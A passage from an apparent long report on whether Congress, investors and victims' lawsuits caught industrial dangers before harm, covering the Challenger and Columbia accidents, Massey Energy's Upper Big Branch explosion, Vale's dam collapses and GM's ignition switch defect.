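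The public is also seeing less now that the board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while the department reviews how sensitive they are (Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the dispute for readers in Nevada, where the department conducts underground experiments with nuclear material.

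Meanwhile, the department is trying to make more warhead parts. In August 2026 it revised 46 of its operating directives and canceled four others under a plan called Project Velocity. The department says it will use the plan to judge contractors by results instead of paperwork. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) describes the plan as an apparent attempt to weaken safety rules. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general on November 20 to find out whether contractors had helped write the changes.

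The House has passed a defense bill that would authorize up to $45 million for the board (Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*). Congress can fund the board's staff but cannot nominate its members.

### The dates

GAO's warning that safety competed with production came eight years before the raid, but it was too general to count as raising a particular danger. The specific cases give a less flattering picture:

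| Danger | Insiders knew | Raised through Congress | Harm | Corrected | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leak alarms at Hanford | November 1978 | August 1981 | November 1979 | February 1980 | Minus 21 months |
| Tornado risk at Mound | 1975 | August 1981 | None | Still unfunded in August 1981 | None to measure |
| Weak emergency cooling at Savannah River | By fall 1986 | March 1987 | No such accident | Power cuts from fall 1986 to February 1988 | None to measure |
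| Contaminated groundwater at Rocky Flats | By 1986 | By October 1988 | Built up over decades | Main cleanup finished in 2005 | Negative, probably by decades |
| Bombs that might detonate in a fire | By November 1974 | Spring 1990 | No nuclear detonation | Partly, in June 1990 and September 1991 | None to measure |

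## Did Congress catch the faults in the Space Shuttle?

Congress did not catch either of the faults that destroyed the Space Shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, although engineers had known about both for years. Before the Columbia accident, auditors and safety advisers warned Congress that the program was short of staff and money, but not about the insulating foam that would break Columbia's wing.

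### The joint that failed on Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters gave the shuttle most of its thrust at launch. Morton Thiokol, a listed company, made them in Utah and shipped them in segments to Florida, where workers stacked them so that the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and 12 feet across, sealed each joint, and a layer of putty was meant to keep hot gas off the rubber.

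When a booster ignited, the pressure inside pushed its steel walls outward and the joint opened slightly. The rubber had to spring into the wider gap in a fraction of a second, but cold rubber springs back slowly. Challenger took off on January 28, 1986, after a freezing night. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, and the flame burned into the main fuel tank. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

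The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the fault to the choice of contractor. In 1973 Thiokol's design scored lowest of the four NASA considered, but its price was attractive. In January 1978 John Miller, a NASA engineer, warned that the joint could open too far and recommended redesigning it. A year later, experts at the company that made the O-rings said NASA was using them beyond their intended purpose.

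On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring. In March 1983 NASA formally recognized that it could no longer count on the second ring as a backup, so the failure of a single seal could destroy the shuttle. Managers still began to call some erosion "acceptable", and when the damage exceeded their limit, they raised the limit. In January 1985, on a flight with O-rings at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit, soot got past the first ring in two joints and heat damaged the second ring in one joint.

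That July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's vice president of engineering in writing. In August Thiokol described the damage to officials at NASA headquarters but concluded that the shuttle was "safe to continue flying" if the joints passed a leak test. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued by telephone for a delay because of the cold. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them.

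President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate, and its *Report to the President* came out in June 1986. The House committee agreed with the commission about the joint but not about the underlying failure. The committee thought the commission had put too much weight on poor communication, because news of the damage had reached every level of shuttle management and managers had misjudged it. The committee found that NASA and Thiokol had known of the problem early enough to build new joints before the accident.

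### What Congress had been watching

The committee approved NASA's program every year and had followed the shuttle throughout its development. The committee's detailed chronology of the joint, which runs from 1973 to the morning of the launch, does not record any member of Congress asking about the joint or being warned about it.

Congress sometimes looked into the shuttle's machinery. In the late 1970s a Senate subcommittee asked for an independent review of the main engines, which had been visibly failing on the test stand. The boosters had passed their test firings, so they attracted less attention.

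Two members of Congress flew on the shuttle before the Challenger accident. Senator Jake Garn, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget, flew in April 1985. Representative Bill Nelson, who chaired the House space subcommittee, flew on the last mission before the accident. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology, hot gas eroded O-rings on both flights. Ground crews found the damage only when they took the recovered boosters apart.

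The committee could see the flight schedule. In 1976 NASA had forecast 49 flights for fiscal year 1984, but it flew four. By 1986 it was aiming for 24 a year, and the committee concluded that this goal had directly contributed to unsafe launches. It added that Congress, the White House and the committee itself had helped create the pressure by expecting the shuttle to fly reliably at internationally competitive prices.

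More flights were appealing partly because of how the costs were accounted for. The program had fixed costs of about $1.2 billion a year, and each flight added about $60 million. At eight flights a year, the number NASA flew in fiscal 1985, the average cost was $210 million a flight. At 24 it would have been $110 million, though the total cost would have risen from about $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion.

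Concern about cost had shaped the boosters too. As the Rogers Commission recounts, NASA first planned a fully reusable shuttle that would cost $10 billion to $13 billion to develop, but Congress and the White House budget office disliked the plan. NASA then settled on a design it priced at $6.2 billion. It chose solid-fuel boosters, which it had never used to launch astronauts, because they would be cheaper to develop than liquid-fuel ones. The choice left NASA working with an unfamiliar technology on a tight budget, but it doesn't make Congress responsible for the joint, since a solid-fuel booster can have a sound one.

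Regular expert inspections did no better than Congress. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the shuttle every year, and NASA set up a separate committee in 1980 to check whether it was fit to fly. The House committee found that none of these reviews had discovered how inadequately Thiokol and NASA had tested the joint. An inspector at Thiokol had signed off temperature tests on the seals that nobody had carried out, so an auditor who relied on the paperwork would have believed they had been done. NASA had also cut its safety and quality staff by 71 percent since 1970.

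The committee also admitted that it had perhaps been too ready to take successful flights as proof that the whole program was sound. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times, but it would have had about a 38 percent chance of doing so even if each flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster.

### Thirteen minutes on the stock exchange

Thiokol's investors had a financial reason to worry about the joint, but Thiokol's contract with NASA gave the company little reason to fix it. Thiokol stood to earn a fee of about $75 million for keeping costs down. It would lose $10 million of that fee if a booster failure destroyed a shuttle, and NASA never penalized it for damaged O-rings. Arnold Thompson, a Thiokol engineer who had proposed a short-term fix in 1985, told the committee that the fix would probably have delayed deliveries by a month or two.

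Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, studied how investors reacted to the accident. So many people tried to sell Thiokol's shares that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them 13 minutes after the explosion. By the end of the day they had fallen much further than those of the other three main shuttle contractors:

| Company | Work on the shuttle | Share of sales to NASA | Fall in share price on the day |
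|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Boosters | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | Main fuel tank | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Rockwell | Orbiter and main engines | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | 2.1% |

The public did not learn the likely cause until two weeks later, when the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, showed at a hearing that O-ring rubber loses its elasticity in cold water. Investors seem to have identified the right company months before the official finding. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, an earlier study, likewise found that investors had identified Thiokol within days as the company most likely to suffer.

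Thiokol also depended more on NASA than the others did. James Surowiecki had described the episode in a book about the wisdom of crowds. In Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005), he accepted that this dependence might explain part of the gap. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that it would account for a fall of only about 4.5 percent.

The Columbia accident gives more reason for doubt. *Shuttle disaster affects aerospace stocks* (2003) reports that shares in Alliant Techsystems, which by then owned Thiokol's booster business, fell 11.7 percent on the first trading day after the accident. The drop was almost the same as Thiokol's in 1986, but this time the boosters had worked. An investment bank had downgraded the stock because of the accident, which may have added to the selling. Still, investors in 1986 may have been right partly because they would have sold the booster maker's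 shares after any shuttle accident.

Even if investors did identify the culprit, they did so only after seven people had died. Maloney and Mulherin found no fall in Thiokol's shares before the accident, and no published sign that stock analysts knew about the O-rings, although Thiokol had asked for help with the problem at a meeting of outside engineers three months earlier. An earlier fall in the share price would still have been too vague to count as a warning about the danger.

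Thiokol's shareholders lost about $200 million that day, close to Maloney and Mulherin's rough estimate of what the accident eventually cost the company. Most of that estimate was lost profit on future rocket contracts. Settlements with the astronauts' families came to $7 million.

### After Challenger

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and a steel lip that kept the gap from widening. At a hearing in February 1987, the agency's head, James Fletcher, told Congress that NASA was carrying out all 73 of the House committee's recommendations (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *NASA's Response to the Committee's Investigation of the "Challenger" Accident* (1987)).

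Manuel Lujan, the committee's senior Republican, praised the repairs but was not sure NASA had stopped thinking of the shuttle as a routine, economical transport service. He also warned colleagues against supervising details such as how to design a booster or how often to test it. But if they left such questions to NASA, they would again depend on its managers to tell them when something was wrong.

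### Warnings before Columbia

By the late 1990s both GAO and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel were worried about the shuttle. In August 2000 GAO reported that NASA's shuttle workforce had fallen from about 3,000 in 1995 to about 1,800 in 1999, and that the remaining workers showed signs of overwork and stress. NASA had already stopped the cuts in December 1999 and begun hiring again.

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as the panel's chair, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He worried that NASA kept postponing safety improvements to save money and that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin, though he did not expect an accident on the next flight.

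This was a clear warning, delivered in person to the legislators responsible for NASA nine months before Columbia's last launch, but it didn't identify a particular part for them to ask about. The panel was also poorly protected, because NASA's head appointed its members. Two days after the accident, The New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of its nine members after the panel criticized the shuttle's budget. Some of them thought the agency wanted to silence them, while NASA said it wanted to bring in new people.

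### The foam

Pieces of the foam insulation on the shuttle's main fuel tank had been breaking off since the first flight in 1981. NASA's original rules did not allow any debris to hit the shuttle. But the shuttle kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, much as their predecessors had treated the eroded O-rings.

At least two people outside NASA, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University, had studied the danger. In 1990 they completed a study of the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of reentry. They warned that insulation coming off the tank and boosters could damage the tiles, and estimated that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the risk. The study went to NASA, which had paid for it, and not to Congress. It also concerned tiles, whereas the foam that fatally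 damaged Columbia hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank and dented a booster. Managers ordered an analysis but let shuttles fly again before it was finished. On January 16, 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided not to get them. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

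More staff might not have saved Columbia, since the engineers had noticed the foam strike and asked the right question. GAO's warning describes the general condition of the program better than it explains this decision.

### What the accident board concluded about Congress

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, held that the White House and Congress had to recognize the part their decisions had played in the accident. NASA's budget had lost 13 percent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, and the shuttle program's budget had lost much more. The board argued that years of tight budgets and ambitious promises had led managers to put the schedule first. It did not describe any foam repair that NASA had requested and Congress had refused to fund.

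NASA's main promise was to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. The station was over budget, and the White House and Congress were waiting to see whether NASA could keep to a plan. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Grounding the shuttle to study the foam would have put that date at risk, just as stopping to redesign the booster joint would have set back the plan for 24 flights a year.

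Before flights resumed in July 2005, NASA redesigned the tank to leave out the piece of foam that had hit Columbia. On the first flight, another large piece came off a different part of the tank, and NASA waited a year before launching again.

| | Challenger's booster joint | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders knew | January 1978 | By June 1983, when foam first came off the same part of the tank |
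| Raised through Congress | After the accident | After the accident |
| Harm | January 28, 1986 | February 1, 2003 |
| Corrected | September 1988 | Partly in July 2005, further by July 2006 |
| Lead time | Negative | Negative |

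## Could investors who saw a danger in a mine stop it?

Investors sued the directors of Massey Energy, a US coal company, over mine safety almost three years before an explosion killed 29 of its miners. They won a settlement that changed how the company was supposed to report on safety, but managers went on breaking the rules. Investors in the Brazilian mining company Vale had a warning in 2015, when a dam it half owned collapsed. In 2019 a second dam collapsed and killed 270 people. Pension funds then asked the whole industry the same questions about dams.

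### A lawsuit almost three years early

Don Blankenship became Massey's chief executive and chairman in November 2000. In October 2005 he told the heads of its underground mines to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything other than "run coal", such as building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation. Days later he wrote again to deny that he put profits ahead of safety. In 2006 a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine in West Virginia killed two miners. According to later reports, one of Blankenship's troubleshooters had told him about unsafe conditions there as little as six days earlier. This account comes from *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011), an opinion written eight years before the Blue Bell case, on evidence that never went to trial.

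In July 2007 the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, a Massey shareholder that pays people injured by Johns-Manville's asbestos products, brought a derivative suit against Blankenship and other directors and officers. The trust accused them of a "conscious failure" to make Massey obey safety and pollution laws, according to its law firm, Motley Rice (2008), and asked for changes in how the company was governed. Within 18 months Massey had agreed to pay a record $20 million penalty for water pollution and had pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges over the Aracoma fire.

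In June 2008, Irene Berger, a West Virginia judge, approved a settlement that required Massey to appoint one vice president for safety and another for the environment. Massey also had to publish a yearly social responsibility report for shareholders. A safety and environmental committee of the board had to report to the other directors every quarter on whether the company was obeying mine safety law, while Blue Bell's directors had no comparable system.

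### What changed and what did not

The new vice president for safety was supposed to report to the board's committee but reported to Blankenship instead, according to NPR's *Unsealed Documents Reveal Lax Attention To Safety Before Mine Blast* (2011). The committee did not start collecting information from the company's compliance system until after the explosion, when the directors first learned that Blankenship had set up safety reporting in violation of the court's terms.

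Massey published its first report to shareholders in August 2008, describing it as an overview of the company's "accomplishments in improving the safety of coal mining" (Massey Energy, 2008). The trust and other investors later complained that the report contained none of the information the settlement required on whether Massey was complying with worker safety rules (West Virginia Record's *Supreme Court rules against Massey shareholders in contempt proceeding*).

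One shareholder, Vernon Mercier, brought a second derivative suit, which alleged among other things that the directors were not keeping to the settlement. Federal judge David Faber dismissed it on September 30, 2009. Cravath's *Shareholder Derivative Action Against Massey Energy Dismissed* (2009) explains that the first settlement had already disposed of Mercier's claims, and that for any that remained, he had not shown it would be futile to ask the board to sue. The judge was also considering whether to penalize Mercier and his lawyers for bringing the case.

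Companies need some protection from being sued repeatedly over the same conduct, and Cravath, which represented the directors, made an ordinary legal argument. But because of the ruling, nobody tested Mercier's allegation, and the explosion happened six months later.

### Upper Big Branch

Federal inspectors had been recording more violations at Massey's mines every year since 2005. In 2009 they issued 10,653 citations and orders, the most in the company's history. The directors knew the numbers were rising but attributed this to inspectors becoming stricter with every coal company. Massey's violations per day of inspection were slightly above the industry average in 2008 and slightly below it in 2009. Bobby Inman, the lead independent director, also agreed with Blankenship that the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration favored unions and was singling out Massey's nonunion mines.

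The first part of this explanation was reasonable, since Ban and Hill found a similar effect when Congress started asking about payment errors. But it could not account for the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. In 2009 inspectors ordered miners out of parts of the mine 48 times over serious violations that managers knew or should have known about, nearly 19 times the national rate. Four other Massey mines had injury rates more than twice the national average that year, but Upper Big Branch did not.

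Injury figures were a poor guide to safety at Massey. Bouchard (2017), in a later opinion in the same Delaware case, recounts allegations that the company discouraged miners from filing injury reports and that staff took several gas monitors into a mine and reported only the lowest reading. Workers would sound an alarm up to 45 minutes before federal inspectors reached them. The federal agency concluded that Massey kept two sets of books at Upper Big Branch and showed inspectors the one that left out hazards.

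On April 5, 2010, a small pocket of methane ignited there. Good ventilation would have kept the gas from accumulating, and working water sprays could have put out the flame. Instead, the flame reached coal dust that had built up for miles, and the dust carried the explosion through the mine. Mine operators are supposed to spread crushed limestone, called rock dust, to keep coal dust from igniting. Massey had given this job to one two-man crew, who did it part-time with faulty equipment. Of 1,803 dust samples that inspectors took afterward, 79 percent failed to meet the federal standard.

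People inside the company knew about these problems. Inspectors had cited the mine for rock dust in each of the previous 15 months. About three months before the explosion, an inspector learned that a foreman had reported a ventilation fault and the supervisor had told him not to worry about it. The government also had the power to do more, and an independent panel found that timely enforcement by the federal agency might have prevented the explosion (NPR's *Mine Safety Agency Could Have Prevented Deadly Disaster* (2012)).

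### Why a correct warning changed so little

The trust was right that Massey's leaders were ignoring safety law, but the settlement mostly added people and reports, which help when the person in charge does not know about a hazard. Blankenship controlled safety decisions large and small, and the settlement kept him as both chief executive and chairman. The new safety officer could tell him about a violation but had no power to overrule him.

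The directors did have that power. Inman had talked to Blankenship about retiring as early as two years before the explosion, but dropped the subject when it happened because he did not want to signal a lack of confidence. In November 2010 a committee of two newly appointed directors concluded that Massey needed a new "tone at the top", although its review found nothing "inadequate or deficient" in the company's safety programs (NPR's *Internal Review Scorned Massey Image and CEO* (2011)). Blankenship left in December with about $12 million in severance.

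Fines gave the company little reason to change. The 515 citations and orders at Upper Big Branch in 2009 brought $897,325 in penalties, or about $1,740 each. That was about 56 cents for each of the 1.6 million tons of coal the company planned to ship from the mine in the rest of 2010. Losing the mine was far more expensive, and Massey took a $166.6 million charge for the disaster. Strine thought this made it harder to believe that Blankenship had knowingly put the mine at risk. But a manager who has broken a rule for years without an explosion may stop expecting one, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings.

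The trust could go back to court, which had kept the power to enforce the settlement, but it did so only on April 16, 2010, eleven days after the explosion, when it asked the court to hold the directors in contempt. Its evidence at that point came from newspapers, television and radio (West Virginia Record's *Shareholder says Massey violated court order*). The federal agency publishes mine citations, so the trust could have found the rising numbers earlier, but the settlement depended on an outside shareholder to notice a breach.

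It is debatable how much credit the trust deserves for complaining early. Its complaint concerned the whole company, citing the Aracoma deaths and polluted water among its examples. That is more specific than a remark about poor safety culture, but a director could not have learned from it that Upper Big Branch needed more rock dust.

### The claim that came with the company

Investors who held Massey's stock from before the explosion until the company agreed to be sold came out ahead. The stock closed at $53.05 on the last full trading day before the explosion and fell to about $31 by August 2010. In January 2011 Alpha Natural Resources, a rival with a better safety record, agreed to buy Massey for stock and cash then worth $69.33 a share, 27 percent more than Massey's price on the day of the explosion. Coal stocks had risen in the meantime, but the offer was still about 7 percent above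 what Massey's price would have been if it had risen with them.

Massey shareholders filed new derivative suits within weeks of the explosion, and later asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to stop the company's merger with Alpha. They objected that the board had never worked out what the claims against the directors were worth. Under Delaware law those claims belonged to Massey, so Alpha would acquire them along with the mines. The shareholders wanted the claims put in a trust for Massey's owners instead.

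Strine refused on May 31, 2011, the day before Massey's shareholders were due to vote on the deal. He thought the suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss, because there was evidence that the directors had made only a token effort after the 2008 settlement. He reasoned that a company with a criminal record cannot defend itself just by pointing to activity. But he doubted that the claims were worth much compared with the company's sale price of about $7 billion. The shareholders' expert had estimated that the disaster cost Massey $900 million to $1.4 billion. To recover any of that, the shareholders would have to prove that each director knowingly failed in their duty. If they succeeded, the directors' insurance might not pay, and few directors could cover such a sum themselves.

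The merger closed in June 2011 and ended both sets of cases. West Virginia's highest court ruled in 2013 that the trust and two other investors could no longer enforce the 2008 settlement because they no longer owned Massey stock. Justice Robin Davis objected in her dissent in *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust v. Don L. Blankenship* (Davis, 2013) that 13 people "can no longer be held accountable" for evading safety rules. The Delaware suit remained pending through criminal investigations and Alpha's bankruptcy until Bouchard dismissed it in 2017. He wrote that the claim would have been viable without the merger, but he thought the result was fair because Alpha had paid for Massey's assets and taken on its debts. No court decided whether the directors had broken their duty of oversight.

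### Who paid and who received

Investors who sued over their own losses did better. They accused Massey of misleading the market about safety, such as by saying it put "safety first, production second". They settled for $265 million, and Berger, by then a federal judge, approved the settlement in June 2014. The money went to people who had bought Massey stock between February 1, 2008, and July 27, 2010, and lost money on it (Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014)). Cleary Gottlieb's *Alpha Natural Resources Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2014) reports that they had claimed more than $1.2 billion, so they recovered about 22 percent before lawyers' fees.

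Alpha paid the settlement in cash and expected about $70 million back from insurers, and none of the defendants admitted wrongdoing (Coal Age (2014)). Alpha had to cover the remaining $195 million or so itself, and former Massey shareholders had received a 46 percent stake in Alpha. If they had all kept their stock, they would have borne about $90 million of that.

A separate agreement between Alpha and federal prosecutors in December 2011 covered the miners' families. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alpha Natural Resources Inc. and Department of Justice Reach $209 Million Agreement* lists $1.5 million for each of the 29 families and the two injured survivors, or $46.5 million in all. Families could also sue the company themselves. The agreement required Alpha to spend at least $80 million on safety in its underground mines, including digital ventilation monitors and better rock-dusting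 equipment. Prosecutors thus secured a written commitment to the kind of physical repairs missing from the shareholders' settlement, but only after the explosion.

Prosecutors also charged individuals. Gary May, a former superintendent at the mine, got 21 months in prison for obstructing inspectors, and David Hughart, who had run another Massey subsidiary, got 42 months (Robbins Geller's *In re Massey Energy Co. Sec. Litig*). In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, but acquitted him of deceiving investors and regulators. He served a year in prison. The conspiracy charge covered January 2008 to April 2010, which included the whole period between the trust's settlement and the explosion.

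### Two dams in Brazil

Iron ore mines produce tailings, a wet waste of finely ground rock, which companies store behind dams. The cheapest kind is the upstream dam, which builders raise in steps on top of the waste already there. If the waste holds too much water, it can start to flow like a liquid, making the dam collapse with almost no warning.

On November 5, 2015, the Fundão dam collapsed near Mariana, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The mud killed 19 people and ran down the Doce River to the Atlantic. The dam belonged to Samarco, a company owned equally by Vale and the Australian miner BHP.

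Some investors sued Vale in New York that December over what it had told the market about Samarco's safety, and settled for $25 million in 2020. The ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds questioned both of Samarco's owners about their dams. Activists bought a few shares so they could criticize Vale's safety record at its annual meetings, but they had almost no votes. Fabio Schvartsman, who became Vale's chief executive in 2017, adopted the slogan "Mariana never again". Most investors waited for the stock to recover, and by January 2019 it had risen more than fivefold from its low in early 2016, helped by higher iron ore prices.

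Vale told investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams had certificates of stability. One of these dams was Dam I at Brumadinho, another upstream dam in Minas Gerais. Engineers describe a dam's stability with a factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor below 1 should fail. In 2018 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Dam I with a factor of 1.09, although experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

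Dam I collapsed on January 25, 2019. Many of the 270 people it killed worked for Vale, whose offices and cafeteria stood directly below the dam. Vale's shares fell by about a quarter on the next trading day in São Paulo, erasing some $19 billion of value. The day after that, Vale promised to dismantle its ten remaining upstream dams, which it could have promised after Mariana.

In April 2022 the SEC sued Vale for misleading investors. It alleged that the company had known for years that Dam I did not meet international standards, had hidden information from its safety auditors and had removed auditors who might refuse to certify it. Vale settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million, about 0.3 percent of what its shareholders had lost on that first day.

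Massey's investors could have found thousands of citations in public records. Vale's investors had access to much less evidence, because the worrying calculations were in private engineering reports. If an investor had asked Vale in 2018 whether Dam I was safe, the company would have truthfully answered that it was certified.

### Asking the whole industry

After Brumadinho, the Church of England Pensions Board, which invests clergy pensions, joined the Swedish ethics council in a campaign covering every large listed mining company. In April 2019 they began writing to companies on behalf of investors who managed more than $10 trillion. They asked for the location, height, design and safety record of each tailings dam, and wanted the chief executive or chairman to sign the answers. They eventually contacted more than 700 mining and energy companies, and almost half replied, including most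 of the largest.

The answers produced the first large public database of tailings dams. Daniel Franks, a mining researcher at the University of Queensland, and colleagues analyzed 1,743 of the dams in 2021. Companies reported that about 10 percent had at some point raised notable stability concerns or failed to be certified as stable, and the share was higher for upstream dams. The true figure could be higher, since companies were reporting on their own dams and those with the worst dams had the most reason not to reply.

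The investors also helped write the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in August 2020 with the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Council on Mining and Metals, an association of big mining companies. The standard has 77 requirements. A company must have independent experts review its most dangerous dams, and it must name an executive who is responsible for the dams and communicates regularly with the board. The requirement to communicate with the board addresses the failure at Massey, where the safety officer's reports went to Blankenship.

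Members of the mining council promised to bring their most dangerous dams up to the standard by August 2023 and the rest by August 2025. Some dams still fell short after the second deadline. The standard is voluntary, and until recently companies mostly assessed themselves. In 2025 the standard's sponsors set up a separate institute to organize outside audits.

Investors seem to have achieved more across the industry than inside either company. Because they owned shares in many mining companies, they had a reason to care about dams in general, which broadly fits Gordon's theory of systematic stewardship. Sharing the work also left each fund with less to do, and a company that refused to answer stood out when its rivals had replied. Disclosure laws can let investors make similar comparisons. After Congress required mining companies in 2010 to report safety violations to investors, violations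 and injuries fell at the mines affected.

A questionnaire cannot stop a particular dam from failing, and nobody has shown that the campaign has made failures less common. Large failures are so rare that a few years without one would not prove much. The campaign also has little influence over companies that do not need investment from foreign pension funds. A dam at Jagersfontein, a privately owned diamond-waste operation in South Africa, burst in 2022. In 2025 another failed at a Zambian copper plant controlled by a Chinese state company and polluted the Kafue River.

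| Danger | Insiders knew | Raised by investors | Harm | Corrected | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard for safety rules at Massey | By 2006 | July 2007 | April 5, 2010 | Under Alpha, from June 2011 | About 33 months |
| Weakness of the Fundão dam at Mariana | By August 2014 | December 2015 | November 5, 2015 | Not before the collapse | Minus 1 month |
| Weakness of Dam I at Brumadinho | By 2017 | By large investors, only after the collapse | January 25, 2019 | Not before the collapse; Vale is still removing similar dams | Negative |

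## When have lawsuits by victims found a danger first?

A lawsuit over one fatal crash revealed that General Motors (GM) had quietly replaced a defective part, and a suit over a farmer's dying cattle revealed what DuPont knew about a chemical in local drinking water. Both suits helped bring about repairs that regulators and shareholders had failed to obtain. But the suits came after years of harm, and other outsiders had identified the GM defect first.

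### What discovery can reach

In a US civil case, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. A victim's lawyer can request internal documents, send the company written questions and question its employees under oath. Experts can take the product apart. If the company refuses, the judge can order it to comply and penalize it if it disobeys.

Regulators often have powers similar to those of a victim's lawyer, but they have far more to look at. A lawyer may spend years on one car. In 2015 the defects office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, received about 330 complaints a day and set aside about 90 percent of them. Shareholders can get board papers under Delaware's records law, but those papers leave out anything managers never told the board.

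The lawyer still has to know what to ask for, and the request has to be relevant to the case. Most victims' lawyers also work for a share of the winnings, so they turn down cases that would cost more to investigate than they are likely to bring in.

### A switch that turned too easily

GM admitted most of the following facts in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2015) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. In 2001 the company specified that turning the key of its new Saturn Ion from "run" to "accessory" should take at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque. A spring and plunger inside the ignition switch were supposed to provide the resistance. The switch repeatedly turned with less torque than specified in tests in 2001 and early 2002. The engineer in charge, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell," approved it anyway. GM later used it in the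 Chevrolet Cobalt too.

A bump from the driver's knee could now turn the key and shut off the engine while the car was moving, along with the power steering, the power brakes and the airbags. Some GM employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the key in that position, but the engineers who handled complaints about stalling did not realize that the same fault disabled the airbags. In 2005 they rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin, and a manager kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Only about 430 customers received the key insert that the bulletin recommended.

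The first death in GM's account occurred in July 2004. In April 2006 the engineer approved a switch with a longer plunger for new cars but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them.

Outsiders nearly identified the cause in 2007. In February, a Wisconsin state trooper who had examined a Cobalt in which two teenagers died reported that the key seemed to have been in the "accessory" position, which had kept the airbags from inflating. Researchers at Indiana University suggested the same cause in April.

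At GM, injury claims helped identify a defect that the recall process was supposed to catch. Lawyers handling the claims noticed a pattern and in July 2011 took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the company's safety investigators. The following spring, engineers visiting a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned and sent a colleague to buy fishing scales to measure the force. In June 2012 an expert for the plaintiffs in a Virginia crash also blamed the ignition switch. GM now had the likely cause but could not explain why newer cars seemed safe, and it delayed a recall while it looked for an explanation and a remedy.

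### The Melton case

Brooke Melton, 29, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. Her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, argued that the ignition switch had cut her power steering. GM denied making any design change that would affect the torque needed to turn the switch. Cooper's expert, the engineer Mark Hood, compared her switch with a later one and found that the plungers were different. Hood's firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), measured the torque at 9.24 newton-centimeters for a 2005 switch and 17.57 for a new replacement, according to a House hearing record.

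On April 29, 2013, Cooper showed X-rays of the two switches to GM's switch engineer, who denied under oath that he knew of any change. The next day the engineer took two switches apart and saw the difference. He has since acknowledged that he must have ordered the change.

GM hired its own expert to check and told the investigator on the case to wait. On June 22 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when the airbag in his 2007 Cobalt failed to open. In August GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million. GM announced the first recall on February 7, 2014, covering about 700,000 cars. Cooper complained to NHTSA that GM had left out other models with the same switch. By March the recall covered more than 2 million cars.

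The lawsuit revealed that the part had changed. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM's board hired to investigate, told senators that GM's staff understood this only after the plaintiffs' expert took the switches apart (Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). Even then, the recall took another ten months.

### What reached the board, and what Congress added

According to Glasscock (2015) in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*, GM's directors first heard of the ignition switch in February 2014. GM's lawyers could settle a case for up to $5 million without asking the general counsel, and they settled the Melton case for that amount. So neither the general counsel nor the board saw the warning from outside lawyers that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous.

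Shareholders brought a derivative suit, arguing that the directors should have made sure such warnings reached the board. The board had created the post of chief risk officer in 2010 and given the job to the company's auditor a year later. But board committees had reviewed a list of 25 top risks, including product quality. Glasscock, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit because the directors had a reporting system and no sign that it was failing. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016), a day after the parties submitted the case.

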